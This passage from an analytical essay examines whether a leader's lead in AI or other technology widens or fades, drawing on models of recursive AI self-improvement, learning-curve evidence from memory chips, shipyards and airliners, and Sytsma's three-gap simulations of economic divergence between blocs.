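The condition on r treats AI research as a single process. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, extends this kind of analysis to laboratories that learn from each other. He starts with a number for one laboratory that resembles the reproduction number in epidemiology, which is the average number of people that each infected person infects:

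reproduction number = recursive gain × operational closure ÷ frontier hardening

Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Operational closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. Frontier hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If the recursive gain is 3, the closure is 0.5 and the hardening is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75. An extra improvement then leads to further improvements that are 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 times the size of the original, and the effect dies away. If the reproduction number is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

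Hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore improve quickly while its number is below 1, and a laboratory whose number has just passed 1 may look the same as before. Telling them apart would require measuring whether each improvement in AI contributes more to the next one than the previous improvement did.

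The number can also rise above 1 for a while and then fall. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75 because half of the potential gain is lost on the way to the next system. It climbs to about 1.06 as AI takes over more of the process, then drops back below 1 as progress gets harder. The acceleration ends, but the laboratory keeps the capability it has gained.

### Feedback between laboratories

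When there are several laboratories, Burtsev gives each its own reproduction number and adds a number for every link between two of them. The number for the link from A to B measures how much an improvement at A contributes to later research at B. Together these numbers form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole network. This is in effect the factor by which gains multiply each round, once many rounds have passed.

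Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and the link in each direction is 0.4. Neither can sustain acceleration alone, but together they can, because each improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. The network's reproduction number is therefore 1.1. The table shows the effects of a 1-unit improvement at A.

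| Round | Further gain at A | Further gain at B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.03 |

The total grows while the difference between the laboratories almost disappears, so the feedback that speeds up the industry can also bring its members closer together. If A had a reproduction number of 1.1 and shared nothing, its gains would also grow by 10 per cent a round, but B would get none of them.

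The network can do better than its members only if the links run both ways. If A learns from B but B learns nothing from A, the network's number stays at 0.7. A still gains from B's work and may pull further ahead, but A's improvements don't lead to further improvements at B.

Burtsev also compares three imaginary worlds. In the first, laboratories keep nearly everything secret, and the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1.00. In the second, every laboratory's number is below 1, but the laboratories learn a lot from each other. In the third, rival blocs of countries put more effort into research and share less evenly. Each bloc's own number is below 1, but the number for the network is about 1.15.

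The next table shows when the first competitor in each world reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means broad competence across many tasks, and ASI means much greater ability at the same tasks. Delay is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research.

| Imaginary world | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
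|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback himself because nobody has measured it, so these figures are not forecasts. He also assumed that AGI lies halfway to the limit of present methods and ASI four-fifths of the way, and that AGI would take 24 years without any feedback. Research effort and delay also differ between the worlds, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of openness. It does show that the open world can move from AGI to ASI fastest even with the least research effort. In the closed world, the gaps between laboratories gradually widen.

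### Limits on computing power

The most direct objection to this argument is that AI research may depend more on computing power than on labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10 per cent. If a developer already has more ideas than it can test, a million more AI researchers will mostly add to the untested ideas.

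In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their basic model, it can. When they allowed for the growing scale of the most advanced AI models, they found that each is of limited use without more of the other. Because the two analyses give opposite answers from the same data, the question remains open. Chan and colleagues add that a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work at a large scale, and AI might get better at this.

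A shortage of computing power would favour whoever had the most chips, which might be the leader or a follower. The formula for research labour implies that a follower with twice the leader's computing power can match the leader's research labour with AI that is half as efficient. A leader with both better software and more chips would be harder to catch.

Better algorithms may also be useful only to developers that can train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

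capability = the smaller of (algorithmic efficiency, training computing power) × training computing power

If a developer has 100 units of training computing power, raising its algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles its capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 200, adds nothing until the developer gets more computing power. Until then, a rival with the same computing power and an efficiency of 100 would have equally capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the real limit may be less strict, since developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale only because they expected computing power to keep growing.

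### The time that experiments take

Some research takes time no matter how many AI researchers a developer has. Training an advanced model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

In Burtsev's model, a small advantage in this case can't grow faster than ln(reproduction number) ÷ delay, however much research a laboratory does. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the advantage can double at most about once every ten months if improvements take six months to feed back into research, or about once every twenty months if they take a year.

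Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that AI can't approach infinite capability by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves. Progress can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time if each improvement is proportionally larger than the last. Slow experiments would therefore rule out the most extreme explosions but wouldn't prevent a lead from widening. They would also give followers more time to respond. A rival six months behind is two generations behind if each generation takes three months, and 26 generations behind if each takes a week.

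### Rivals that automate at nearly the same time

The first developer to automate most of its research may not be the only one for long. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI already does a large part of their coding or research work, so several developers could reach that point within months of each other.

In the earlier example with r at 1.5, A was 10.4 times as efficient as B after 24 months. If B starts one month behind instead of six, A is only 1.7 times as efficient at that point. Acceleration still widens the gap, but much later, and both developers may reach the limits of software or computing power first. A one-month lead is also small enough that other advantages, such as a large new data centre, could outweigh it.

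The example assumes that B learns nothing from A during those two years. If B learned each new method within a month of A discovering it, and had the computing power to use it, B would never be more than a month behind.

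## Why technological leads can fade

Rivals usually pick up some of what a leader learns. The leader's own learning may also slow down, it may forget some of what it learned, and its experience may be useless for the next generation of products. These effects all strengthen the catch-up side of Sytsma's gap equation. Economists have measured several of them in factories and shipyards, so the competitors in this section are mostly manufacturing firms, and a lead usually means a lower unit cost.

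### How knowledge reaches rivals

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they usually learned in detail how it worked within about a year. Knowledge reached rivals through suppliers, customers and patents, as well as through hiring engineers and taking products apart.

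*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reviews accounts of how knowledge spread among makers of memory chips. In Silicon Valley, engineers moved between firms and talked informally. Japanese engineers changed jobs less often, but the government-owned telephone company NTT passed chip designs and production technology to other Japanese firms at little cost. In the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese firms had also bought licences from American companies that Japan barred from investing there directly.

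### What chipmakers gain from each other's output

When a factory starts making a new chip, up to 90 per cent of its output can be defective. With experience, that share can fall below 10 per cent. Irwin and Klenow studied how much of this experience also helps other firms. They used quarterly sales figures from 1974 to 1992 for 32 makers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, covering seven generations of chip. Lacking cost data, they inferred each firm's cost from the chip's price and the firm's market share, using a standard model in which a larger share implies a lower cost.

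Costs fell by an average of 20 per cent each time a firm's experience doubled, which is the 80 per cent learning curve of the earlier examples. But a firm's experience included some of what its rivals had made:

experience = own output + about 0.3 × other firms' output

A company therefore learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself. The ratio was 0.28 when the other firm was in the same country and 0.32 when it was abroad, a difference too small to matter.

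The table shows how leakage at this rate changes the advantage of the leader that has made 400 units over the follower that has made 100.

| | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Leader's unit cost as a share of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 400 | 100 | 64% |
| Leakage between the two firms | 430 | 220 | 81% |
| Leakage, with 1,000 more units made by other firms | 730 | 520 | 90% |

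Leakage also limits how far ahead the leader can get. Even if the leader makes every unit from now on, the follower gains 0.3 units of experience for each one, so the leader can never have more than about 3.3 times the follower's experience, and its unit cost can't fall below 68 per cent of the follower's. Without leakage, the leader's cost advantage would grow for as long as it kept learning.

The same estimates give some support to the view that leads grow. The leader learns about three times as much from a sale as its rival does, so it has good reason to compete hard for that sale. Irwin and Klenow summarised their result in *Sematech*, a 1996 article on the American chip industry's research consortium, by saying that most production knowledge stays inside the firm. Spillovers still matter because there are so many other firms. The rest of the world had usually made more than three times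 as many chips as any one company, so a typical company gained more experience from other firms' output than from its own.

The result weakens the case for subsidising a national champion. If knowledge spreads between countries as easily as within them, a country that pays its firms to gain experience is also partly paying for foreign firms to learn. Irwin and Klenow also found no sign that Japanese firms learnt faster than others, although many people believed this was how Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips. The data were too imprecise to show whether Japanese firms learnt more from each other than American firms did.

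The figure of 0.3 is approximate because it depends on how strongly buyers react to prices. Under other plausible assumptions, it ranges from about 0.2 to 0.4. The learning rate is also uncertain. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience, the average learning rate was still 18 per cent, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped to 1.3 per cent. They also couldn't tell how the knowledge travelled. Some of it may have been exchanged as part of a bargain, for instance when engineers at rival firms traded information, which would not strictly count as a spillover.

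### Shipyards in the Second World War

Learning is unusually easy to see in wartime shipbuilding because many yards built the same ship at the same time. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that 16 American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in four years.

Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, concluded that learning from other yards was an important source of productivity growth in wartime shipyards and may have contributed more than each yard's own experience. But they also concluded that a yard learnt little from each ship built at another.

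Each yard had many others to learn from, so it could learn a lot from them in total even if it learned little from each ship they built. Suppose 16 yards have each built the same number of ships, and a yard learns only a tenth as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one of its own. Each yard then learns 1.5 times as much from the other 15 yards' ships combined as from its own. If there were only two yards, learning from each other's ships at the same rate would hardly narrow a lead. A leader with many competitors working on the same problem is therefore easier to catch than a leader with one.

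Followers may also gain most from others' experience when they first start production. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that yards which began building Liberty ships later were more productive at first than the early yards had been. But they found no sign that yards kept learning from each other once in production. Thornton and Thompson's results suggest that yards did keep learning from others, though only a little from each ship.

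### Why copying is cheaper than inventing

A follower knows that a product can be made, and often roughly how. It can skip the approaches that failed. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared the cost of developing 48 new products with the cost of imitating them. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as development and took about 70 per cent as long. Even when successful products were patented, competitors imitated about 60 per cent of them within four years.

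Suppose each improvement costs the leader $100 million to develop and the follower $65 million to copy, and both spend $650 million a year. The leader makes 6.5 improvements a year and the follower copies 10. If the leader starts seven improvements ahead, the follower catches up in two years.

Once a follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy and must pay the full cost of development itself. Cheap imitation therefore explains why a follower would catch up with the leader, but not why it would overtake. Imitation costs also varied widely around the average, and for about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. AI may be different, because a developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers.

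### Absorptive capacity

A firm that does no research may not understand what leaks to it. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to recognise, absorb and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", and argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm builds it largely through its own research. Their model has roughly this form:

knowledge gained = own research + absorptive capacity × (leakage × rivals' research + public research)

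Suppose rivals do 100 units of research, of which 40 per cent leaks, and universities publish another 20 units, so 60 units are available to a follower. A follower that does 10 units of its own research and can absorb half of what is available gains 10 + 0.5 × 60, or 40 units of knowledge. If it cuts its own research to 2 units and its absorptive capacity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, it gains 2 + 0.1 × 60, or 8 units, which is 32 fewer than before.

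Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of American firms, combining data on research spending with a survey of research managers. If firms do research partly to understand the work of others, they should do more of it where that work is harder to understand. In general, spending did rise more with the importance of basic science in a field than with that of applied science, which firms can use with less preparation. The evidence is indirect because they did not observe how much outside knowledge any firm absorbed.

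Leakage therefore saves a follower less work than it first appears, and it helps some followers far more than others. A competent rival with a large laboratory may catch up quickly, while a firm that has dropped out of research falls further behind even though both can read the same papers. Cohen and Levinthal warned that in a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in research can fall behind permanently, because it may not notice the next important idea and so sees no reason to start again.

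### When learning slows

Even if none of its knowledge leaks to rivals, a leader may run out of things to learn. In chip production, the cost of each working chip depends on the share of chips that work, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Early on, a leader with 20 per cent working chips has half the unit cost of a follower with 10 per cent. Later, when the leader has reached 95 per cent and the follower 90 per cent, the leader's unit cost is only about 5 per cent lower.

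*Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another analysis of quarterly data on DRAM firms, confirms that learning is strongest at the beginning of a chip's life. It also finds less learning overall after accounting for firms making several generations of chip at once.

Spending on research can have the same kind of limit. Adlakha and colleagues find that their result about learning also holds for investment in quality, if each gain in quality adds less to profit than the one before. This isn't always the case, and Mobileye is one exception.

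### New generations of technology

Even after a leader has learned all it can from making its present product, that experience could give it a head start on the next one. In the 1980s, many people in the American chip industry expected this of DRAM. They called it a "technology driver" because they thought experience with one generation would lower the cost of later generations and of other chips. If so, a government could give its firms a lasting lead by subsidising them through one generation.

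Irwin and Klenow found that experience with the previous generation of chips made a noticeable difference in only two of the seven cases they tested. It helped firms move from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. In the other five cases, the effect was too small or too uncertain to matter. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, a lead in production experience soon disappeared.

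The list of producers changed accordingly. Seven firms without experience in DRAM entered the market with the 64-kilobit chip, and five others left. With the next generation, four entered and three left. Of the 32 firms in the study, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments made all seven generations. Intel, which had sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, decided to leave the business in 1985. Samsung leapfrogged the established producers. It had made neither 4-kilobit nor 16-kilobit chips, but it bought a licence for a 64-kilobit design from the American firm Micron in 1983 and was the world's largest DRAM producer within about ten years.

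*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that a firm loses some knowledge even when it transfers a production process between its own factories, because part of what engineers learn while developing the process applies only where they developed it. It also finds that improvement in chipmaking comes from deliberate work to reduce defects and costs, not simply from making more chips. A follower that puts more effort into this work can therefore improve faster than a leader with greater output.

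These results concern production experience, and a firm can carry other advantages from one generation to the next, such as money, skilled researchers and loyal customers. The argument about AI research automation also depends on a direct link between generations, which memory chips mostly lacked.

### Organisational forgetting

Firms can also lose knowledge while still making the same product. Workers leave or move to other tasks, taking with them knowledge that was never written down. Economists call this organisational forgetting.

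The best-known example is the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. The economist C. Lanier Benkard studied the labour used to build the 250 aircraft Lockheed produced between 1970 and 1984. Under the ordinary learning curve, the hours needed for each aircraft should have kept falling as the total number built grew. They fell steeply at first, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s.

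Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) explains this with a model in which experience decays. His estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 4 per cent of its experience each month, or 39 per cent a year. He also found that experience with the earlier versions of the TriStar carried over only partly to a later one.

If firms forget at this rate, old output soon stops mattering. Suppose a leader has experience equivalent to building 100 aircraft, its rival has 50, and both then build the same number each year. The gap shrinks from 50 to about 30 after one year, 19 after two and 4 after five. Without forgetting, the gap would stay at 50, although it would matter less as both firms gained experience.

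Some industries lose knowledge more slowly, and estimates for the same industry can differ widely. Argote and her colleagues calculated that a wartime shipyard would keep only about 3 per cent of its knowledge after a year without production. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives and found that knowledge was lost much more slowly.

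### How forgetting can protect a leader

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski, Yaroslav Kryukov and Mark Satterthwaite, 2010) showed that forgetting can hurt the follower, even though the leader has more to forget.

One model is much like Cabral and Riordan's but adds a chance that each firm forgets some of what it has learned in any period, slipping back a step on its learning curve. This chance is higher for a firm that knows more. Without forgetting, a follower that keeps selling eventually catches up, but with forgetting it may never do so.

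Forgetting can preserve a lead that would otherwise fade. Suppose learning stops once a firm has experience equal to 60 aircraft, and the leader sells 30 a year while the follower sells 10. If firms never forget, the follower reaches 60 after six years and its costs then match the leader's. If each firm loses 39 per cent of its experience every year, the follower's experience levels off at about 26 aircraft, because the 10 it adds each year only replace what it forgets. The leader sells enough to stay above 60. On an 80 per cent learning curve, the follower's unit cost remains about 30 per cent higher than the leader's for as long as sales stay the same.

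Besanko and his colleagues also work out what prices the firms would choose. Each sale a firm makes denies its rival a chance to replace the knowledge it is forgetting, which gives both firms a further reason to cut prices sharply when they are level. Once one is clearly ahead, the other may find the price war too expensive and settle for a small share of the market. If it later starts to catch up, the leader can cut prices again to push it back.

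Whether a lead lasts depends on how quickly firms forget. If they forget slowly, one may get ahead, but the other eventually catches up. If they forget very quickly, neither gains enough from a sale to make a price war worthwhile, so no large lead develops. Lasting leads appear between these extremes. Even then, the same costs and demand can produce several outcomes, from a modest lead to near-total dominance, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

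The aircraft industry has some features of this model. In later work on wide-bodied airliners, Benkard notes that manufacturers pay billions of dollars to enter the market, then have to sell a new aircraft for less than it costs to build until experience brings their costs down. Lockheed had spent $2.5 billion on developing the TriStar. When demand fell and it cut production, it lost experience just when it needed lower costs, and it never built another airliner. Forgetting hurt Lockheed, which was behind, and left its larger rival Boeing with one fewer competitor.

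### How long market leaders stay in front

The studies of chips, ships and aircraft each follow one industry. In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007), the economist John Sutton examined market shares in a range of Japanese industries over more than two decades. He began with the disagreement between the business historian Alfred Chandler, who held that leading firms tend to keep their position for a long time, and followers of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who expect new competitors to replace them.

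Sutton objected that "a long time" means little without something to compare it with. A firm that is well ahead will usually stay ahead for years even if its lead does nothing to help it, because a large gap takes a long time to disappear by chance. Showing that being ahead is itself an advantage requires showing that leaders stay ahead longer than they would by chance alone.

A market leader can keep or lose its place by chance alone. Suppose one firm has 40 per cent of a market and its nearest rival has 30 per cent, and the gap between them changes at random by about 3 percentage points in a typical year, as likely to shrink as to grow. The leader then has about a 70 per cent chance of staying in front throughout the next ten years, and a slightly better than even chance over twenty. So a company that has led its market for two decades may have no self-reinforcing advantage, and one that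 loses its lead after five years may have had such an advantage but been unlucky.

Market shares can also hide a change in the technological lead, because a firm with strong brands and a large sales force can keep its customers while it copies a rival's better product.

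## The view that the outcome depends on a threshold

Forces that widen a lead and forces that close it usually act at the same time. A leader may learn from its customers while engineers who leave take what they know to rivals. On a third view, the outcome depends on which forces are stronger, so a modest change in either can switch the race from followers catching up to the leader pulling away.

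Sytsma develops this view in a RAND study of two economic blocs, each a country or group of countries, rather than two firms. He uses "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can't restore the balance. The term refers to income, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would let its holder dominate the world.

### Three gaps that feed one another

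The one-line gap equation is a simplified part of a model with three gaps. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work AI does for the leader. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy. All three are differences of logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 1 means 2.7 times as much.

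In words, the three equations are:

growth of technology gap = head start + its own feedback + learning from deployment

growth of deployment gap = head start + push from better technology + its own feedback − hardware shortage

growth of hardware gap = head start + reinvested income + its own feedback

In symbols, with y for the income gap:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

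dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The head starts φ, ξ and ψ fade over time. A bloc learns only from AI that it runs, so learning depends on the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. If investment quickly follows productivity, the income gap is x + z when hardware is plentiful and x + h when it is scarce. Slower investment delays part of the income gap, but not the part that comes directly from better technology and wider use.

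| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | What the technology gap does by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | What the deployment gap does by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | What the hardware gap does by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Reinvestment of income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
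| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |

When λ is negative, the gap closes by itself, with decay rate |λ|. A positive λx means better technology directly speeds up its own improvement, as when AI automates AI research.

### How deployment can widen the gap

A lead can grow in this model even if technology spreads to the follower. Suppose hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps both decay at a rate of 0.2 a year, and each gap adds 0.9 times its own size to the other every year. If the technology gap is held at 1, it adds 0.9 a year to the deployment gap, which rises until its own decay cancels that increase, at 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. A deployment gap of 4.5 then adds 0.9 × 4.5, or 4.05, to the technology gap each year, while decay removes only 0.2, so the technology gap grows.

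The same steps with symbols give the condition for what Sytsma calls the development flywheel:

β × ρ > λx × λz

For the gaps to grow, the rate at which deployment improves technology, multiplied by the rate at which better technology increases deployment, must exceed the product of the two decay rates. In the example, the first product is 0.81 and the second is 0.04, so both gaps eventually grow at 0.7 a year and double about once a year. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader that is twice as capable as its rival becomes 4 times as capable after a year and 16 times after two.

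This agrees with the study's stability conditions. For the gaps to close, λx + λz must be negative and λx·λz − β·ρ must be positive. Here the sum is −0.4, which meets the first condition, but the difference is −0.77, which fails the second.

### How reinvestment in hardware can widen it

When hardware is scarce, better technology no longer leads to wider deployment, because there are no spare chips to run it on. The push from technology to deployment, ρ, then drops out of the condition. The leader can still widen its lead by spending its extra income on hardware, running more AI and learning from it. The gap grows if:

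β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The term in brackets combines the decay of the hardware gap with the extra income that the hardware earns. With the flywheel's learning rate of 0.9, reinvestment of 0.1 and decay rates of 0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is −0.2 × −0.1, or 0.02. The gap still grows, but at about 0.15 a year instead of 0.7.

Appendix A of Sytsma's study adds two requirements for the gaps to close when investment is fast. The bottleneck has to hold back deployment, and λx + λh + μ has to be negative. This example meets both and fails only the comparison above. The version with slow investment has the same comparison, multiplied by a positive number. Slow investment can therefore delay the growth of a gap that this loop drives, but can't prevent it.

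### Four possible worlds

Sytsma illustrates the model with four archetypes. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade quickly and feedback is weak. In the "stable gap", all three gaps decay at 0.15, with values of 0.2 for learning, 0.4 for deployment from technology and 0.05 for reinvestment. The "development flywheel" uses the values in the examples above. In the "intelligence explosion", the technology gap reinforces itself at 0.1 a year and the other feedbacks between technology and deployment are weak.

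The table shows how fast the gaps eventually grow or shrink in each. These figures are calculations from the study's formulas, with fast investment.

| Archetype | Rate per year if hardware is plentiful | Rate per year if hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | +0.70 | +0.15 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.14 | +0.20 |

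The stable gap grows when hardware is plentiful, because 0.2 × 0.4 (0.08) exceeds 0.15 × 0.15 (0.0225). It closes when hardware is scarce, because 0.2 × 0.05 (0.01) is less than 0.15 × 0.10 (0.015). Even then, its half-life is about 32 years, so two-thirds of the gap would remain after 20 years.

The equations also determine whether hardware becomes scarce. If the three gaps start out equal, the deployment gap immediately outgrows the hardware gap in the stable-gap and flywheel scenarios, so the right-hand column applies to both. In the intelligence explosion, reinvestment is strong enough to keep hardware ahead of deployment. The flywheel then grows at 0.15 and the explosion at 0.14, which fits Sytsma's finding that they lead to comparable income gaps over 20 years.

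Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. If learning and reinvestment in the stable gap are both 20 per cent stronger, the comparison with scarce hardware becomes 0.0144 against 0.0135, so the gap grows instead of closing, but it would take nearly 190 years to double. An observer with 20 years of data could hardly tell this case from the original one.

### How fast knowledge would have to spread

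Imitation can stop the flywheel only if it is very fast. While hardware is plentiful, deployment adds 4.05 to the technology gap each year for every unit of that gap. To offset this, the gap would have to decay at more than 4.05 a year, a half-life of under about two months. When hardware is scarce, the decay rate would have to exceed 0.09 ÷ 0.1, or 0.9 a year, a half-life of under about nine months. These figures are also calculated from the study's formulas, with everything except the spread of knowledge held constant.

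The fastest rate of spread in the simulations is 0.30 a year, a half-life of 2.3 years. Real AI knowledge may spread faster. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the leading American model's advantage over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The measured lead therefore halved about every five months, which is fast enough to stop the flywheel if hardware is scarce but not if it is plentiful.

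The comparison is rough because the model uses a gap in productivity, not a percentage lead on a test, and figures from two dates can't establish a steady rate. The fall also reflects Chinese developers' own research, so it doesn't directly measure how quickly knowledge spread.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody has measured most of the feedbacks in the model. Sytsma therefore drew values at random from the ranges in the first table and ran the model 4,000 times, following each pair of blocs for 20 years. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. He singled out runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the leader then invested a tenth of its income in hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of that investment.

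| Head start and investment | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

About 20 per cent of the runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start made the gaps larger but didn't make divergence more common. This is because divergence in the equations depends on the feedbacks and not on the size of the lead, so even a tiny lead grows once the feedbacks are strong enough.

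Many of the growing gaps stayed small. In the runs that diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology, 80 depended mainly on reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 depended on the pure flywheel. The flywheel condition is easy to meet with the chosen ranges, because two feedbacks drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have an average product of 0.25, while the product of the decay rates can't exceed 0.108. Pure flywheels are still rare because deployment soon runs short of hardware, after which reinvestment takes over.

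In his essay on the study, Sytsma reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, although some of the fastest runs took only three years.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they do not mean there is a 50 per cent chance that one bloc will become 100 times as rich as the other. He drew the technology feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs began with self-reinforcing technology. With his other ranges, every one of those runs has to diverge. His choice of ranges therefore largely determined the low share of runs that converged.

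If exactly five-eighths of the simulation runs had self-reinforcing technology, about 78 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining three-eighths, only about 5 per cent did, and 56 per cent converged. The next table uses these proportions to estimate how the overall results would change with a different mix of the two kinds of run.

| Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Gap closes | Gap reaches 100-fold |
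|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 5% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% |
| 62.5%, as in the study | 21% | 51% |

Someone who thinks self-reinforcing technology is unlikely can therefore accept every equation in the model and still expect most leads to stay modest. Even the row without self-reinforcing technology isn't a forecast, because the ranges for learning and deployment are also guesses.

The two ends of the technology range also have very different support. Sytsma based the lower end on studies of how quickly past research loses its value, for which the usual estimate is 15 per cent a year. The upper end has no historical precedent. He started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is growth of 1.4 a year in logarithms. He then assumed that automation makes progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters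 to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

He rounded this down to 0.5. But the calculation gives a fixed amount by which the logarithmic gap widens each year, whereas λx multiplies the gap. With λx, the widening therefore speeds up as the gap grows. If the leader starts out twice as capable and the gap widens by a constant 0.5 a year, the leader is 24 times as capable after five years. With a λx of 0.5, it is about 4,600 times as capable. The estimates of faster AI research therefore don't directly support the upper end of the range.

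Changing the 100-fold mark matters much less. Lowering it to 50-fold raises the share of runs that reach it by only about one percentage point.

### Acting after the leader is ahead

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt. He took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, went back to when the leader's income passed 5 times the follower's, and introduced one of the policies for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for example through controls on chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing.

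| Policy and strength | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When self-reinforcing technology was driving the gap, late intervention rarely stopped it. Even strong denial delayed the 100-fold mark by only 1.3 years on average in the runs that still reached it. Strong denial worked more often when it started earlier, succeeding in about a quarter of the runs where self-reinforcing technology drove the gap.

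The result partly reflects how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers the technology feedback by 0.06 a year. A feedback of 0.25, the middle of the positive range, falls to 0.19, so the gap still reinforces itself. The policy could remove that self-reinforcement only if the feedback started below 0.06, which covers about an eighth of the positive range. A policy that reduced the feedback by more would do better, but the study doesn't establish whether any real policy could do so.

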